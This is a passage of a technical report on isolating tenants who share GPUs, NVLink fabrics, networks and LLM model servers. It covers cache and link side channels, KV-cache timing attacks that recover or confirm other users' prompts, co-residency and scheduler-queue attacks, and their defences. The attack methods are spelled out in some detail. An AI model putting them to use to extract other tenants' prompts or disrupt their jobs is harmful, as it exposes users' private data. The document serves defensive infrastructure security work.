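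Two tenants can be exposed to each other through the CPU even when the NVLink boundary is correct. Extended GPU Memory (EGM) lets a GPU use part of the CPU's memory as its own. On the GB200, the two GPUs attached to one CPU can both reach that memory, and their accesses skip the translation step that normally keeps virtual machines apart. NVIDIA acknowledges that this violates the isolation boundary if the two GPUs belong to different tenants, and recommends enabling EGM only where partitions consist of whole compute trays. The July 2025 version of its guide gives the same command for enabling and disabling EGM, and that command sets it to false. Operators should therefore use NVIDIA's monitoring command to check whether EGM is on.

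Repairs can also change who shares a partition. Administrators can define a partition by the identities of its GPUs or by their slots in the rack. If they use slots, any tray that a technician inserts into one of those slots joins the tenant's partition, even if the tray came from another tenant's partition. The operator should check partition membership after every repair.

A failed switch tray in a single rack cuts NVLink for all 72 GPUs, whichever partitions they are in. Replacing the tray requires deleting every partition first.

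### The cluster network

Large jobs also send data between racks and servers, often straight from one GPU's memory to another's. InfiniBand, a fast network common in AI clusters, separates tenants with partition keys. A central manager gives each port a list of the keys it may use. Every packet carries a key, and the receiving port drops any packet whose key is not on its list. NVIDIA's current NVSwitches share part of their design with its InfiniBand switches, which is why the racks use keys too. Partition keys do not encrypt data or reserve bandwidth, so tenants with different keys can still slow each other down on a shared cable.

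Ethernet clusters commonly use VXLAN, which wraps each packet in another that carries the number of the tenant's private network. The most important choice is which machine does the wrapping. If the server's operating system does it, a tenant who controls the server could put another tenant's network number on its packets. Bare-metal tenants have that control from the start.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor and operating system. It can wrap and check the packets where the tenant can't interfere. NVIDIA also points out that this saves the host processor time and avoids added delay. The card may still let every tenant reach a few shared services. Tenants' traffic meets at each of these, so the list should be short.

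NVIDIA's *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs*, written for its cloud partners, requires them to send storage, control and outside traffic through a DPU configured to treat its host server as untrusted. It recommends, but does not require, combining VXLAN with access lists on the DPU, so customers should ask whether their provider uses both. It also repeats NVIDIA's advice to give each tenant its own servers.

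NVIDIA offers one controller that sets all three boundaries: VXLAN on the DPUs, InfiniBand keys and NVLink partitions. Using it reduces the risk that a tenant is in the right group on one network and the wrong group on another. However, an attacker who takes over the controller can remove all three boundaries.

### What researchers have learned through NVLink

The first attack across NVLink used a server with eight P100 GPUs, which have direct links and no switches. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) discovered that a GPU's L2 cache stores data from that GPU's own memory even when another GPU requests it. An attacker can therefore reserve memory on the victim's GPU, read it over the link to fill that GPU's cache, and time later reads to see which data the victim has pushed out.

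Two cooperating programs sent 3.95 megabytes per second this way, with 1.3% errors. Even with error correction, they could move 100 GB of model weights in about eight hours. The covert channels between MIG partitions would take years to move the same amount, so an open link is a much greater danger to weights. Dutta and colleagues also used the cache to identify which program was running on the other GPU.

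*NVBleed* looked at the traffic on the links instead. The researchers tested a P100 server and V100 GPUs rented from Google Cloud, and found two leaks:

- **Counters.** NVIDIA's profiling tools let ordinary users read how much data has crossed a GPU's links. Some of these counters include other users' traffic, and they can show its size and direction.
- **Contention.** A transfer takes longer when someone else is using the same link. Even a 4-byte transfer by another program caused a measurable delay of more than 10%.

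The sender in their covert channel copies data over the link to send a 1 and waits to send a 0. The receiver times its own small copies to tell which was sent. On Google Cloud, the channel reached the 70,590 bits per second mentioned earlier, with 4.78% errors. On the P100 server, it reached 60,710 bits per second with 1.86% errors. After accounting for errors, both have a capacity of a little over 50,000 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key takes about five milliseconds to send and 100 GB takes about six months. A version that used the counters reached only 1,880 bits per second because reading them is slow.

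For eavesdropping, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise 18 programs, including ten AI models, and 50 cartoon characters that a victim was drawing with Blender, a 3D graphics program. These are the best F1 scores on Google Cloud:

| What the attacker identified | Timing and counters | Timing only |
|---|---|---|
| One of 18 programs on two GPUs | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| One of 18 programs on eight GPUs | 85.4% | 73.4% |
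| One of 50 characters, same virtual machine | 91.6% | 86.9% |
| One of 50 characters, different virtual machine | 88.6% | Not possible |

In the last row, the victim's virtual machine had GPUs 0 and 1, and the attacker's had GPUs 2 and 3. The victim sent nothing over the link between GPUs 1 and 2, yet the counters on GPU 2 changed in a pattern that depended on the character. The researchers do not explain why.

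For this test, the researchers rented one machine with four V100s from Google and created both virtual machines inside it. They assumed that an attacker could get a GPU linked to a victim's, and did not test whether Google ever gives linked GPUs to different customers.

*NVBleed* reports no response from NVIDIA or Google. The closest thing to a fix is an earlier driver update, from 2019, that lets administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters. This helps when tenants share one operating system, although attacks that use only timing still work there. It doesn't help between virtual machines, because an attacker can install an older driver in their own. Limiting the counters to one reading per second isn't enough either, because the classifier still scored over 40% on the 50 characters, compared with 2% for guessing.

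NVLink partitions should stop most of these attacks. The cache attack and the contention channel both require the attacker to access memory on another GPU, which a partition blocks. The counter leak between virtual machines is harder to rule out, since it appeared on a link that carried no traffic. NVIDIA says that traffic in one partition of a GB200 rack cannot affect another, but it gives no measurements, and the researchers left NVSwitch systems for future work. Until someone tests NVSwitch systems, a tenant with a very high harm level should have a whole NVLink domain to itself, which is one server on an H100 system and an entire rack on a GB200.

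## Many users on one model server

Partitions on a GPU or its links cannot separate tenants who use the same copy of a model. A public chat service usually answers many customers from one program, so their prompts share a GPU context and only the server's code keeps them apart. Attacks across MIG partitions revealed the length of a neighbour's answer, but on a shared model server an attacker can sometimes learn what the neighbour wrote.

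### Batches and the key-value cache

A model server works in steps, and in each step it computes a batch that combines work from many requests. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) report that vLLM, a widely used open-source server, allows between 2,048 and 16,384 tokens per step by default, depending on the GPU's memory. Batching saves time mainly because the GPU reads the model's weights once per step, no matter how many customers' requests are in the batch.

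For each token, the model computes intermediate results called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. The server keeps them in GPU memory, in the key-value (KV) cache. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same text have identical entries for that text. With prefix caching, the server can reuse the first prompt's entries for the second, but only up to the first token that differs.

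vLLM divides the cache into blocks, normally of 16 tokens. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how it labels each one:

key of a block = hash(key of the previous block, tokens in this block, extra values)

Because each key includes the one before it, a match means that the whole prompt matches up to that point.

### How a fast reply reveals someone else's text

Suppose a clinic and an attacker use the same server, and the attacker knows the clinic's standard referral letter.

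1. The clinic sends the letter with a patient's name filled in. The server answers and keeps the letter's entries in its cache.
2. The attacker sends the same letter with a guessed name and asks for an answer of one token.
3. If the guess is right, the server finds the matching blocks and skips that part of the computation.
4. The first token arrives sooner than it would for an unfamiliar text of the same length, so the attacker concludes that someone recently sent this letter.

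In Sun and Xiao's tests of an 8-billion-parameter model on an L40S GPU, a match of 1,024 tokens saved 68 milliseconds and a match of 4,096 tokens saved about 300. The attacker can't confirm a guess just by repeating it, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache.

An attacker who doesn't know the text has to guess it piece by piece. This is easier on SGLang, another open-source server, because it can match single tokens. On vLLM the attacker has to guess a whole block correctly, which is realistic mainly when most of the block comes from a known form.

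### What attackers have recovered

In a simulation, *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) recovered 91.5% of a prompt's tokens, using about 119 queries per recovered token. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed prompts on SGLang with PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of replies instead of their speed. SGLang's scheduler prioritizes waiting requests that match more of the cache, so when the attacker surrounds a group of guesses with filler requests, a correct guess comes back before the wrong ones. The attacker runs a second language model on their own machine to predict likely next tokens.

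On an A100 running Llama 2 13B, PromptPeek recovered all or part of the prompt 95% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it. When the attacker knew the template, PromptPeek recovered all or part of what the user had filled in 99% of the time. Recovering one user's gender, age, weight and height took 60 requests in total.

These rates come from tests with only one other user, and they count partial successes. Without prior knowledge, the attacker fully recovered only 56 of 180 prompts from a commercial marketplace. In a separate test, the recovered text became much shorter with more than about 200 users, because their prompts pushed the target out of the cache. Each simulated user sent 40 requests every three hours, so 200 users together sent less than one request a second. A busy commercial server would clear old prompts sooner, unless it also stored its cache in host memory or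 on disk.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used a second account to send prompts with the same first 95%. They compared 250 reply times for these matching prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

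The audit did not recover any user's prompt. Gu, Li and colleagues could not reliably detect one additional matching token, and their ability to recognise a match fell to chance as the matching text got shorter. Their results show that an outsider could check for a long text they already knew, which is a much smaller leak than PromptPeek's.

Even that check is unreliable on a busy server if the attacker relies on reply time. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Bakar, 2026) measured reply times on a live vLLM server with real users. Times with and without a cache match differed by 0.78 standard deviations on average, but by 0.21 when two test programs added traffic.

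Sun and Xiao found a signal that remains detectable under such traffic. vLLM never idles while requests are waiting, so when a cache match saves time, every request queued behind it finishes earlier. A 1,024-token match made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The attacker can therefore queue short requests behind the guess and time those instead of the reply to the guess.

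The attack's score is its advantage, the chance of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance of giving that answer when it is not. A perfect attacker scores 1, and one who answers at random scores 0. With recorded production traffic replayed at up to half of the server's capacity, a single guess scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Judging by the speed of the guess's own reply scored at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity.

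In another test, the victim asked questions of a system that looked up Wikipedia passages. At half load, an attacker who knew when the victim asked a question could tell 85% of the time which of four passages the system had retrieved first. This would matter to a law firm or a hospital, where the choice of document may itself be confidential.

Testing a long list of guesses is less productive. Sun and Xiao estimate that if only one candidate text in 1,000 is in the cache, a positive answer might be right as little as 14% of the time. They tested only their own servers, and their attack under load checks for a known text but does not reconstruct an unknown one.

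### Salting the cache

A salt is an extra value that the server includes in the key of a prompt's first block. Tinfoil (2026), an AI vendor, compares it to an invisible first word. Since every later key depends on the first, tenants with different salts never reuse each other's blocks, even if their prompts are identical. The tenants still share one pool of memory, so a busy tenant can push out another's entries.

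vLLM reads the salt from a field in each request. A customer who can set that field and learns another customer's salt could share that customer's cache again. The provider's gateway should therefore replace whatever the customer sends with a value based on the customer's login. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes computing this value with a secret key, so that outsiders cannot work it out.

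One salt per account is too coarse if the account belongs to a reseller with many customers. Promptfoo, which maintains a database of AI vulnerabilities, summarises tests of gateways that researchers deliberately set up to pool customers. In five such setups, customers reused each other's cached text. Only the reseller can tell its customers apart, so it has to pass a separate salt for each.

Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, list the default boundaries:

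| Service or server | Who shares a prefix cache by default |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organization |
| Anthropic | One workspace |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | One account |
| Google Vertex AI | One cloud project |
| vLLM | Everyone on the server |

vLLM added its salt after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, a timing flaw in the shared cache, but left it optional. Prefix caching itself is usually on by default in vLLM and SGLang, according to Modular, so an operator who installs vLLM and changes nothing probably has the leak. A code contribution by chang-l (2025) to NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM server also makes the salt optional, with none as the default. Hosted services can have the same gap. Weights & Biases tells customers that identical prefixes may reuse the cache on shared infrastructure unless they set a salt.

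### Splitting one cache among ten tenants

vLLM's documentation describes salting as protection "without compromising performance". Gu, Li and colleagues also expect separate caches to keep many of the benefits, because different users rarely send long matching texts. But Pennas and colleagues cite research that found up to 30% reuse across users in real prompt collections. The cost depends on how often tenants reuse their own text.

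In a hypothetical example, ten tenants use one application, and every prompt has 2,000 tokens. The first 800 are the application's instructions, the next 400 are the tenant's own instructions, and the last 800 are new. We assume that nothing leaves the cache.

If each tenant sends five requests, the server receives 50 × 2,000 = 100,000 prompt tokens.

- **One shared cache:** it computes 800 + (10 × 400) + (50 × 800) = 44,800 tokens, so the hit rate is 55.2%.
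- **Ten separate caches:** it computes (10 × 800) + (10 × 400) + (50 × 800) = 52,000 tokens, so the hit rate is 48%.

| Requests per tenant | Hit rate, shared | Hit rate, split | Extra prompt computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 0% | 56% |
| 5 | 55.2% | 48.0% | 16% |
| 100 | 59.8% | 59.4% | 0.9% |

For comparison, Bakar's live server found 41% of its prompt tokens in the cache. The extra work in the example is always 7,200 tokens, or nine more copies of the application's instructions. Busy tenants spread this work over many requests, but if a tenant returns only after the cache has dropped its entries, the server must process the instructions again every time. The GPU's total work rises by less than the last column shows, because prefix caching doesn't reduce the work of writing answers.

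The extra copies also take up memory, about 7 GB at Wu and colleagues' rough figure of 1 MB per token. Many newer models store much less per token.

Pennas and colleagues found the same dependence in experiments with ten users. Separate caches performed about as well as a shared one when users repeated only their own prompts, but the separate caches' hit rate fell to zero when users repeated only each other's.

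An operator can avoid most of this extra computation by applying the salt only after the application's instructions, as *Governing the KV Cache* suggests. All ten tenants then share one copy of the instructions, and the computation in the example returns to 44,800 tokens. An outsider could still detect that someone is using the application, but this is harmless if its use is public knowledge.

### Defences that keep sharing

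CacheSolidarity, a system by Pennas and colleagues, aims to share tenants' own text safely. It lets a second user reuse a block once, then flags the block and restricts further reuse. In their tests, it achieved up to 70% more cache reuse than separate caches and protected about 96% of the prompts. However, Sun and Xiao detected the first reuse with an advantage of 0.98 and could also read the flags.

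SafeKV, an alternative, uses text rules and language models to keep sensitive prompts private. Pennas and colleagues' version missed secrets such as "I pick up insulin weekly" in about 3% of prompts.

Delaying the reply to a cache match until it looks like a miss doesn't help against Sun and Xiao's attack, because the requests behind it still move forward. Adding random delays to every reply works only if the delays are long. Reducing the attacker's advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the attack.

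Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit on how much a tenant can benefit from text written by k other accounts, which is roughly k times the leakage that the provider allows. If nothing leaks, tenants gain nothing from each other's text, although the provider may still save some energy. Separate salts are therefore the better choice for tenants who distrust each other.

### Adapters on a shared model

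An adapter customises a shared model for one customer without copying all its weights. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 adapter stores 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. One server can therefore hold adapters for many customers.

An adapter changes the keys and values that the model computes, so vLLM includes the adapter's ID in the cache key. Customers with different adapters therefore do not share cached text, but those who use the same adapter, or none, still need salts.

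An adapter trained on a customer's private data may reveal information from that data. The gateway should check which adapters each customer is allowed to use, since otherwise a customer might request another customer's adapter by name.

vLLM can also load new adapters while it is running. This is off by default, and vLLM's *Security* page warns against enabling it where untrusted clients can reach it. Operators should load customers' adapters themselves.

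### When one user's data reaches another

A programming error can do more damage than a timing leak, because it can deliver another user's text directly. The server has to match every result in a batch to the right request and every cached block to the right prompt. If two different prompts produced the same block key, the model would continue from the wrong user's text. To address this risk, vLLM has used SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, by default since version 0.11. It also offers a faster hash, xxHash, but warns that collisions could leak private information between tenants.

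Public evidence of such mix-ups on model servers is limited. In *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a vLLM user reports that one request began repeating endlessly and that others with the same opening text then did the same. Changing the opening slightly stopped the repetition. The user suspects the cache, but the report does not establish the cause. If a damaged cache entry was responsible, separate salts would have confined the problem to one tenant, but they would not help if the server sent a finished answer to the wrong customer.

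### Separate batches and separate servers

Tenants with different salts still share batches, so one tenant's long prompts can delay everyone. By default, vLLM lets a single request ask for up to 16,384 alternative answers, which could exhaust the server's memory. vLLM's documentation suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public services.

An operator can restrict each batch to one trust level, which also protects against attacks that depend on sharing a batch. Sun and Xiao cite such an attack on one mixture-of-experts design, where requests in a batch compete for parts of the model. An attacker who knew the model's internals and controlled the victim's batch could read the victim's prompt.

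Splitting users into separate batches slows generation. Suppose 20 users each receive one token per step, and a step takes 20 milliseconds, mostly to read the weights. If the server alternates between two batches of ten, each user waits about 40 milliseconds per token. The operator would also still need cache salts, because cached text remains after its batch finishes.

Giving each tenant a separate server removes the shared cache, the shared batches and the risk that one process sends a tenant's answer to another tenant's user. It also limits the damage from attacks on the server's controls. Even with an API key set, vLLM leaves some functions open to anyone who can reach them over the network, including ones that pause the server, cancel requests or replace the model's weights. A proxy should block these functions on any server, but if the proxy fails, an attack on one tenant's server doesn't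 affect the others.

Each server needs its own copy of the model. Llama 2 13B takes up 24.3 GB in Pennas and colleagues' setup, so ten tenants with separate servers would need ten 40 GB GPUs, where one might be enough for a shared server. Ten copies of Llama 3 70B would take 1,315 GB, not counting the memory needed for prompts.

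## Writing placement rules for the scheduler

A tenant with its own model server can still share hardware with other tenants, because the scheduler chooses which GPU the server runs on. Placement rules turn each job's trust and harm levels into limits that the scheduler applies whenever it starts a job.

### Who may share what

The table gives the closest sharing the scheduler may allow between two tenants when neither has a very high harm level. Any looser arrangement is also acceptable. From closest to loosest, the options are taking turns on one GPU, separate partitions of one GPU, separate GPUs in one server, separate servers in one link domain, and sharing only the cluster.

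| Trust levels | Closest sharing allowed | Why this is acceptable | Why not closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and high | One GPU, in turns | Neither job is likely to attack, and a program's fatal error normally ends only that program | Under MPS, one job's bug could end both |
| High and medium | Partitioned GPU | MIG gives each job its own memory, cache and compute units | In turns, the less trusted job could fill the GPU's memory or time the other's turns |
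| Medium and medium | Partitioned GPU | The known leaks between partitions mostly reveal the type of model and the length of answers | Either job could be compromised, and time-slicing limits neither one's use of memory |
| Low and low | One server, each in a virtual machine with passthrough | Each job has its own driver and usually holds little worth stealing | On one GPU, hostile code could use timing leaks or flaws in NVIDIA's vGPU manager |
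| Medium and low | One link domain, on separate servers and in separate NVLink partitions | A flaw in the driver or hypervisor exposes only the low-trust job's server | Medium-trust jobs often hold users' data, which a hypervisor flaw could expose |
| High and low | Cluster only | The two jobs have only the network and the control plane in common | A fault in a shared NVLink fabric could stop a large training run |

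The scheduler may place two untrusted jobs closer together than an untrusted job and a medium-trust one. Two untrusted jobs usually have little to lose to each other, while a medium-trust service may hold thousands of users' conversations. Medium-trust and untrusted jobs therefore run in separate link domains. On a server with eight linked GPUs, the link domain is the whole server, so putting the jobs on separate servers is enough. A 72-GPU rack needs more separation because tenants on different servers still share NVLink switches.

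The harm level can override the table. A tenant with a very high harm level should get its own link domain, however trustworthy its neighbours are. Code that can read secrets but has no network access should have its own server, to cut off covert channels to neighbours. Jobs from one team can share GPUs more closely, even through MPS if the team accepts that one bug can stop all of them.

### Enforcing the table in Kubernetes

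Kubernetes schedules pods, which are single containers or small groups of them. Each tenant normally submits pods to its own namespace, a section of the cluster's records with separate permissions. A placement rule then works in stages:

1. The operator divides the servers into pools by giving each server a trust label. Each server also gets a taint, a mark that keeps out any pod without a matching exemption, or toleration.
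2. When a tenant submits a pod, an admission policy reads the namespace's trust level and adds the right label requirement and toleration to the pod. It rejects pods that ask for another pool.
3. A quota caps the number of GPUs that the namespace can request at once.
4. The scheduler discards the servers that do not match, scores the rest and picks one.
5. Dynamic Resource Allocation (DRA), a newer way of requesting hardware, matches the pod to a particular GPU or partition.

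The operator needs both the taint and the label requirement, because a taint keeps other pods out of a pool but does not stop the pool's own pods from running elsewhere.

With DRA, a tenant writes a claim that describes the device it needs. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation*, a pod can use only claims in its own namespace, so tenants in different namespaces cannot use each other's claims. The scheduler can still assign their claims to the same GPU if the GPU's driver allows multiple allocations. A rule for tenants that need a whole GPU should exclude GPUs that allow this.

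Kubernetes (2026) released version 1.37 on 26 August. The Kubernetes release calendar schedules 1.38 for 16 December 2026, so 1.37 is the current version.

| Feature | Use in placement rules | Status in 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Server labels, server taints and quotas | Create pools and cap each tenant's use | Stable |
| Admission policies | Reject or rewrite a job's constraints | Stable |
| Admission policies loaded from disk | Protect the policies from changes through the cluster's own interface | Beta |
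| Core DRA | Match jobs to particular devices | Stable |
| Device taints | Reserve or withdraw a single GPU | Stable |
| Partitionable devices and consumable capacity | Allocate parts of a GPU | Beta, on by default |
| Gang scheduling and workload-aware preemption | Start or evict a job's pods as a group | Beta |
| Device compatibility groups | Avoid mixing MIG and vGPU on one GPU | Alpha, off by default |

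Several of these features are recent. Core DRA became generally available in Kubernetes 1.34 (Kubernetes, 2025), and Cloudsmith's *Kubernetes 1.36* listed policies that rewrite jobs among the features becoming stable in that release. Device taints became stable only in 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026).

Managed services may run an older version. Documentation from CoreWeave, a GPU cloud, lists device taints as alpha and off by default, so customers should check their own cluster before relying on them. Some DRA features also need support from the GPU's DRA driver. NVIDIA donated its driver to the Kubernetes project, which took over the driver's governance in spring 2026, as Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending April 05, 2026* (2026) reported.

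### Enforcing the table in Slurm

Many research clusters use the Slurm scheduler. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as mature and stable but less suited to containers and to services that grow and shrink.

A pool in Slurm is called a partition, and the operator can list which accounts may use it. The operator can also limit how many GPUs each account uses, and a job-submission script can reject or change a job, much as an admission policy does. These features have been in Slurm for years, so their release status is less of a concern.

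Slurm's multi-category security plugin comes closest to implementing the decision table. It labels jobs and lets only those with the same label share a server. By default, it applies the labels and the sharing restriction only to jobs that request them, so the operator has to make both mandatory. Because the plugin can only test whether two labels match, the operator would have to give high- and medium-trust jobs a common label to let them share a server.

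The operator must also turn on Slurm's device restrictions. Without them, Slurm assigns GPUs to a job but does not stop the job from opening another tenant's GPU on the same server.

### How the rules fail

**A missing label** can leave a server open to everyone. If a rule bars low-trust jobs from servers labelled "high" and a technician forgets to label a new server, low-trust jobs can run there. It is safer to write rules as permissions, so that an unlabelled server accepts no tenants, and to give unlabelled jobs the lowest trust level. Red Hat warns that labels tend to become inconsistent as clusters grow. Correcting a server's label does not move the jobs already running there. To stop a compromised server from relabelling itself to attract sensitive jobs, operators can use a label prefix that Kubernetes does not let servers set on themselves.

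**A tenant can edit its own job's constraints** if no admission policy checks them. In Kubernetes, a tenant might:

- add a toleration for another pool's taint.
- name a server directly in the pod, which bypasses the scheduler. With DRA, the server will not run the pod until the scheduler has allocated its claim, but GPU requests through an older vendor plugin have no such safeguard.
- put an empty toleration in a DRA claim, which exempts the claim from every device taint.
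- request administrative access, which can open devices that are already in use. Kubernetes allows this only in namespaces with a special label, so permission to label namespaces is as sensitive as access to the GPUs.

The policy has to check edits to jobs as well as new jobs. In Slurm, for example, users can change a job while it is waiting, so a script that checks only new submissions would miss the change.

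**A fallback to any free GPU** may go unnoticed until the cluster is busy, because jobs in a test on a quiet cluster always get their first choice. As Zhang and Liao explain, Kubernetes and Google's Borg express placement rules as configurable scores. A score is only a preference, so when the preferred pool is full, the job goes to the highest-scoring server left. Trust rules should therefore discard unsuitable servers before scoring starts. DRA also lets a tenant list alternatives, such as a whole GPU or, failing that, part of one, so the admission policy has to check each of them.

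If an external service that runs admission checks stops responding, Kubernetes either rejects new jobs or lets them through, depending on how the operator configured it. Policies that Kubernetes evaluates itself avoid this problem because they need no outside service. If they are loaded from disk, they also take effect as soon as the cluster's API server starts.

### The chance of meeting a chosen victim

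Suppose a victim uses one of N GPUs and the scheduler places each of an attacker's jobs at random. One job misses the victim with probability 1 − 1/N, so the chance that at least one of k jobs lands on the victim's GPU is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k

With 50 placements on 500 GPUs, an attacker has about a 9.5% chance of reaching the target's GPU. The chance rises to about 55% if the attacker needs only to reach the same server, because the 500 GPUs fill about 63 servers of eight.

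*A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-Tenant Public Clouds* (Varadarajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) uses a more general formula, with v/N in place of 1/N, for a victim with v instances on separate machines. A victim with ten GPUs out of 500 would meet the attacker about 64% of the time, so large tenants are much easier to find.

The operator has to limit how often a tenant starts jobs, as well as how many GPUs it holds. With a quota of five GPUs, the attacker can start five jobs, which gives five placements and a 1% chance. Stopping and restarting those jobs nine times raises the total to 50 placements and brings the chance back up to 9.5%.

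Dividing the cluster into pools by trust level prevents an attacker from sharing a GPU with a victim in a different pool. If both are in the same pool, a smaller pool makes sharing more likely. In a pool of 100 GPUs, an attacker who makes 50 placements has about a 39% chance of landing on the victim's GPU. The pools therefore help only if the operator has judged the attacker's trust level correctly.

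Real schedulers do not place jobs at random, which can help the attacker. In 2015, Varadarajan and colleagues found strategies for getting onto a victim's server in the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds that succeeded up to ten times as often as they would have under random placement. Earlier research had shown that clouds often put virtual machines on the same server if they started at about the same time, even if they belonged to different customers. An attacker could exploit this by sending the victim's website extra traffic, waiting for the victim to add machines, and then starting its own. The clouds have changed since these studies.

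Placement rules can still help an attacker get onto a victim's server. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) studied serverless clouds, where customers submit short functions and the provider chooses the servers. They worked out how a scheduler behaves by sending ordinary requests, and got functions from different accounts onto the same server in Microsoft's Azure Functions. Some schedulers they studied favour servers that already hold the software packages a function needs, so an attacker can try to land on the victim's server by requesting the same packages. A GPU scheduler that favours servers with a model already loaded might be exploited in the same way.

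DRA is predictable too. It checks groups of devices in the alphabetical order of their names and takes the first one that fits.

*Defending against Co-residence Attack in Energy-Efficient Cloud* (2022) lists several defences for virtual machines: random placement, moving machines periodically, and using past behaviour to separate likely attackers. Moving a GPU job usually means saving and reloading everything in its memory, so frequent moves would add a lot of overhead. Random placement within the correct pool adds less, but it scatters small jobs and leaves fewer whole servers free for large ones.

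### What recent schedulers take into account

Most research on GPU schedulers aims to keep GPUs busy and waits short. Mamirov simulated 1,000 jobs on 64 GPUs in eight servers. Among four simple policies, GPU utilization ranged from 45.2% with first-come, first-served to 67.4% with shortest-job-first, which left 156 jobs waiting more than 30 minutes. The best new policy, Hybrid Priority, reached 78.2% and left 12 jobs waiting that long. It scores jobs by their remaining time, their time in the queue and the number of GPUs they need.

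In *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a university cluster of 219 GPUs. Average utilization was 19.8%, yet short jobs waited a median of 47 minutes, longer than they typically ran. Each group had a fixed quota that it used up in bursts and then left idle. DeepShare lends idle quota to jobs that it can stop later. In simulations based on records from two clusters, it raised average utilization to 70.58% and cut the average wait by 46% compared with the best existing sharing method that needed no changes to users' programs.

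DeepShare also puts two jobs on one GPU through MPS if it predicts that neither will slow down much. It must be allowed to stop at least one of them. A bug in one tenant's experiment could therefore crash another tenant's production job. An operator who adopts this kind of scheduler should add a trust check before the slowdown check.

In *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds*, Zambianco, Fasol and Doriguzzi-Corin (2025) present a scheduler that accounts for MIG's rigid layouts. On an 80 GB A100, one small partition in the wrong position can block a partition with four compute slices, even if enough slices are free. The scheduler tries each new partition on every GPU and picks the one where it blocks the fewest future partitions. In simulations of 100 GPUs, it accepted more jobs than the alternatives. They also write that MIG shields tenants from side-channel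 attacks, but the leaks Gu and colleagues measured on the H100 show that this claim is too strong.

By contrast, *Kumo* (Shao, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that includes attackers and victims. With 512 servers and 200 ordinary tenants, changing the scheduler changed the chance of co-residency by orders of magnitude. Denial of service depended mainly on how long requests ran, how the queue worked and how much capacity the cluster had. An operator may therefore be able to prevent much unwanted co-residency by changing the scheduler, but that change is unlikely to stop a tenant from flooding the cluster.

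| Study | What the scheduler considers | Does it model an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Mamirov | Time, waiting and number of GPUs | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Unmet quota, predicted runtime and slowdown | No, but exaggerated demand gains nothing |
| Zeng and colleagues | Quotas, priority and the links between GPUs | No |
| Zambianco and colleagues | Usable MIG positions | No, it relies on MIG for isolation |
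| Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues | Memory needs and GPU activity | No |
| Shao and colleagues | Several policies for comparison | Yes, but for serverless functions, not GPUs |

None of the five GPU schedulers takes trust into account. An operator can still use any of them inside a pool where the decision table allows every pair of tenants to share.

### The queue as an attack surface

A tenant can harm others without ever sharing a GPU with them, because all of them compete for places in the queue.

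**Starvation** means that a job waits indefinitely while others overtake it. Mamirov's Hybrid Priority policy is meant to prevent this by raising a job's score as it waits, but under the published formula, waiting can at most double the score. The penalty for using many GPUs multiplies the score by 0.8 for a one-GPU job and by 0.2 for a 16-GPU job. If both jobs have the same remaining time, a new one-GPU job scores twice as high as a 16-GPU job that has waited for hours, so a tenant could hold up the large job by steadily submitting small ones. The formula also cuts a job's score to a third after five minutes of waiting, and the score does not recover until 15 minutes have passed.

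A cap on each tenant's waiting jobs would limit this attack. Zeng and colleagues' Kant scheduler, which runs in several data centres, instead lets small jobs go ahead while a large one waits, but stops them once the large job has waited too long.

Tenants can **inflate their priority** wherever the scheduler uses their claims without checking them. Under Mamirov's formula, a ten-hour job starts with a score of 1/11, or 0.09. If its owner could claim that it needs only six minutes, it would start with a score of 0.91, ten times as high. The operator can discourage this by stopping jobs at their declared limit.

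Exaggerating demand can work the same way. Suppose a tenant has a quota of ten GPUs, is using five and asks for 100. A scheduler that divides GPUs received by GPUs requested would get 5% and might prioritize the tenant. DeepShare divides by the smaller of the quota and the request, so it gets 50% whether the tenant asks for ten GPUs or 100. It also predicts runtimes from each tenant's history, but in ordering the queue it uses them only to break ties between jobs from tenants equally far from their guaranteed share.

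In **forced preemption**, a tenant repeatedly reclaims its GPUs to keep borrowers from making progress. Preemption means stopping a running job to give its GPUs to another. If a borrower saves its progress once an hour and the owner takes the GPU back every 50 minutes, the borrower never saves any progress. The owner needs no special access and can do this with a series of short jobs within its own quota. Zeng and colleagues warn that repeated preemption can starve low-priority jobs, so Kant preempts only under strict conditions. DeepShare is less likely to stop a job that it has already interrupted. An operator can also guarantee borrowers a minimum running time, or charge owners for a minimum period each time they reclaim a GPU.

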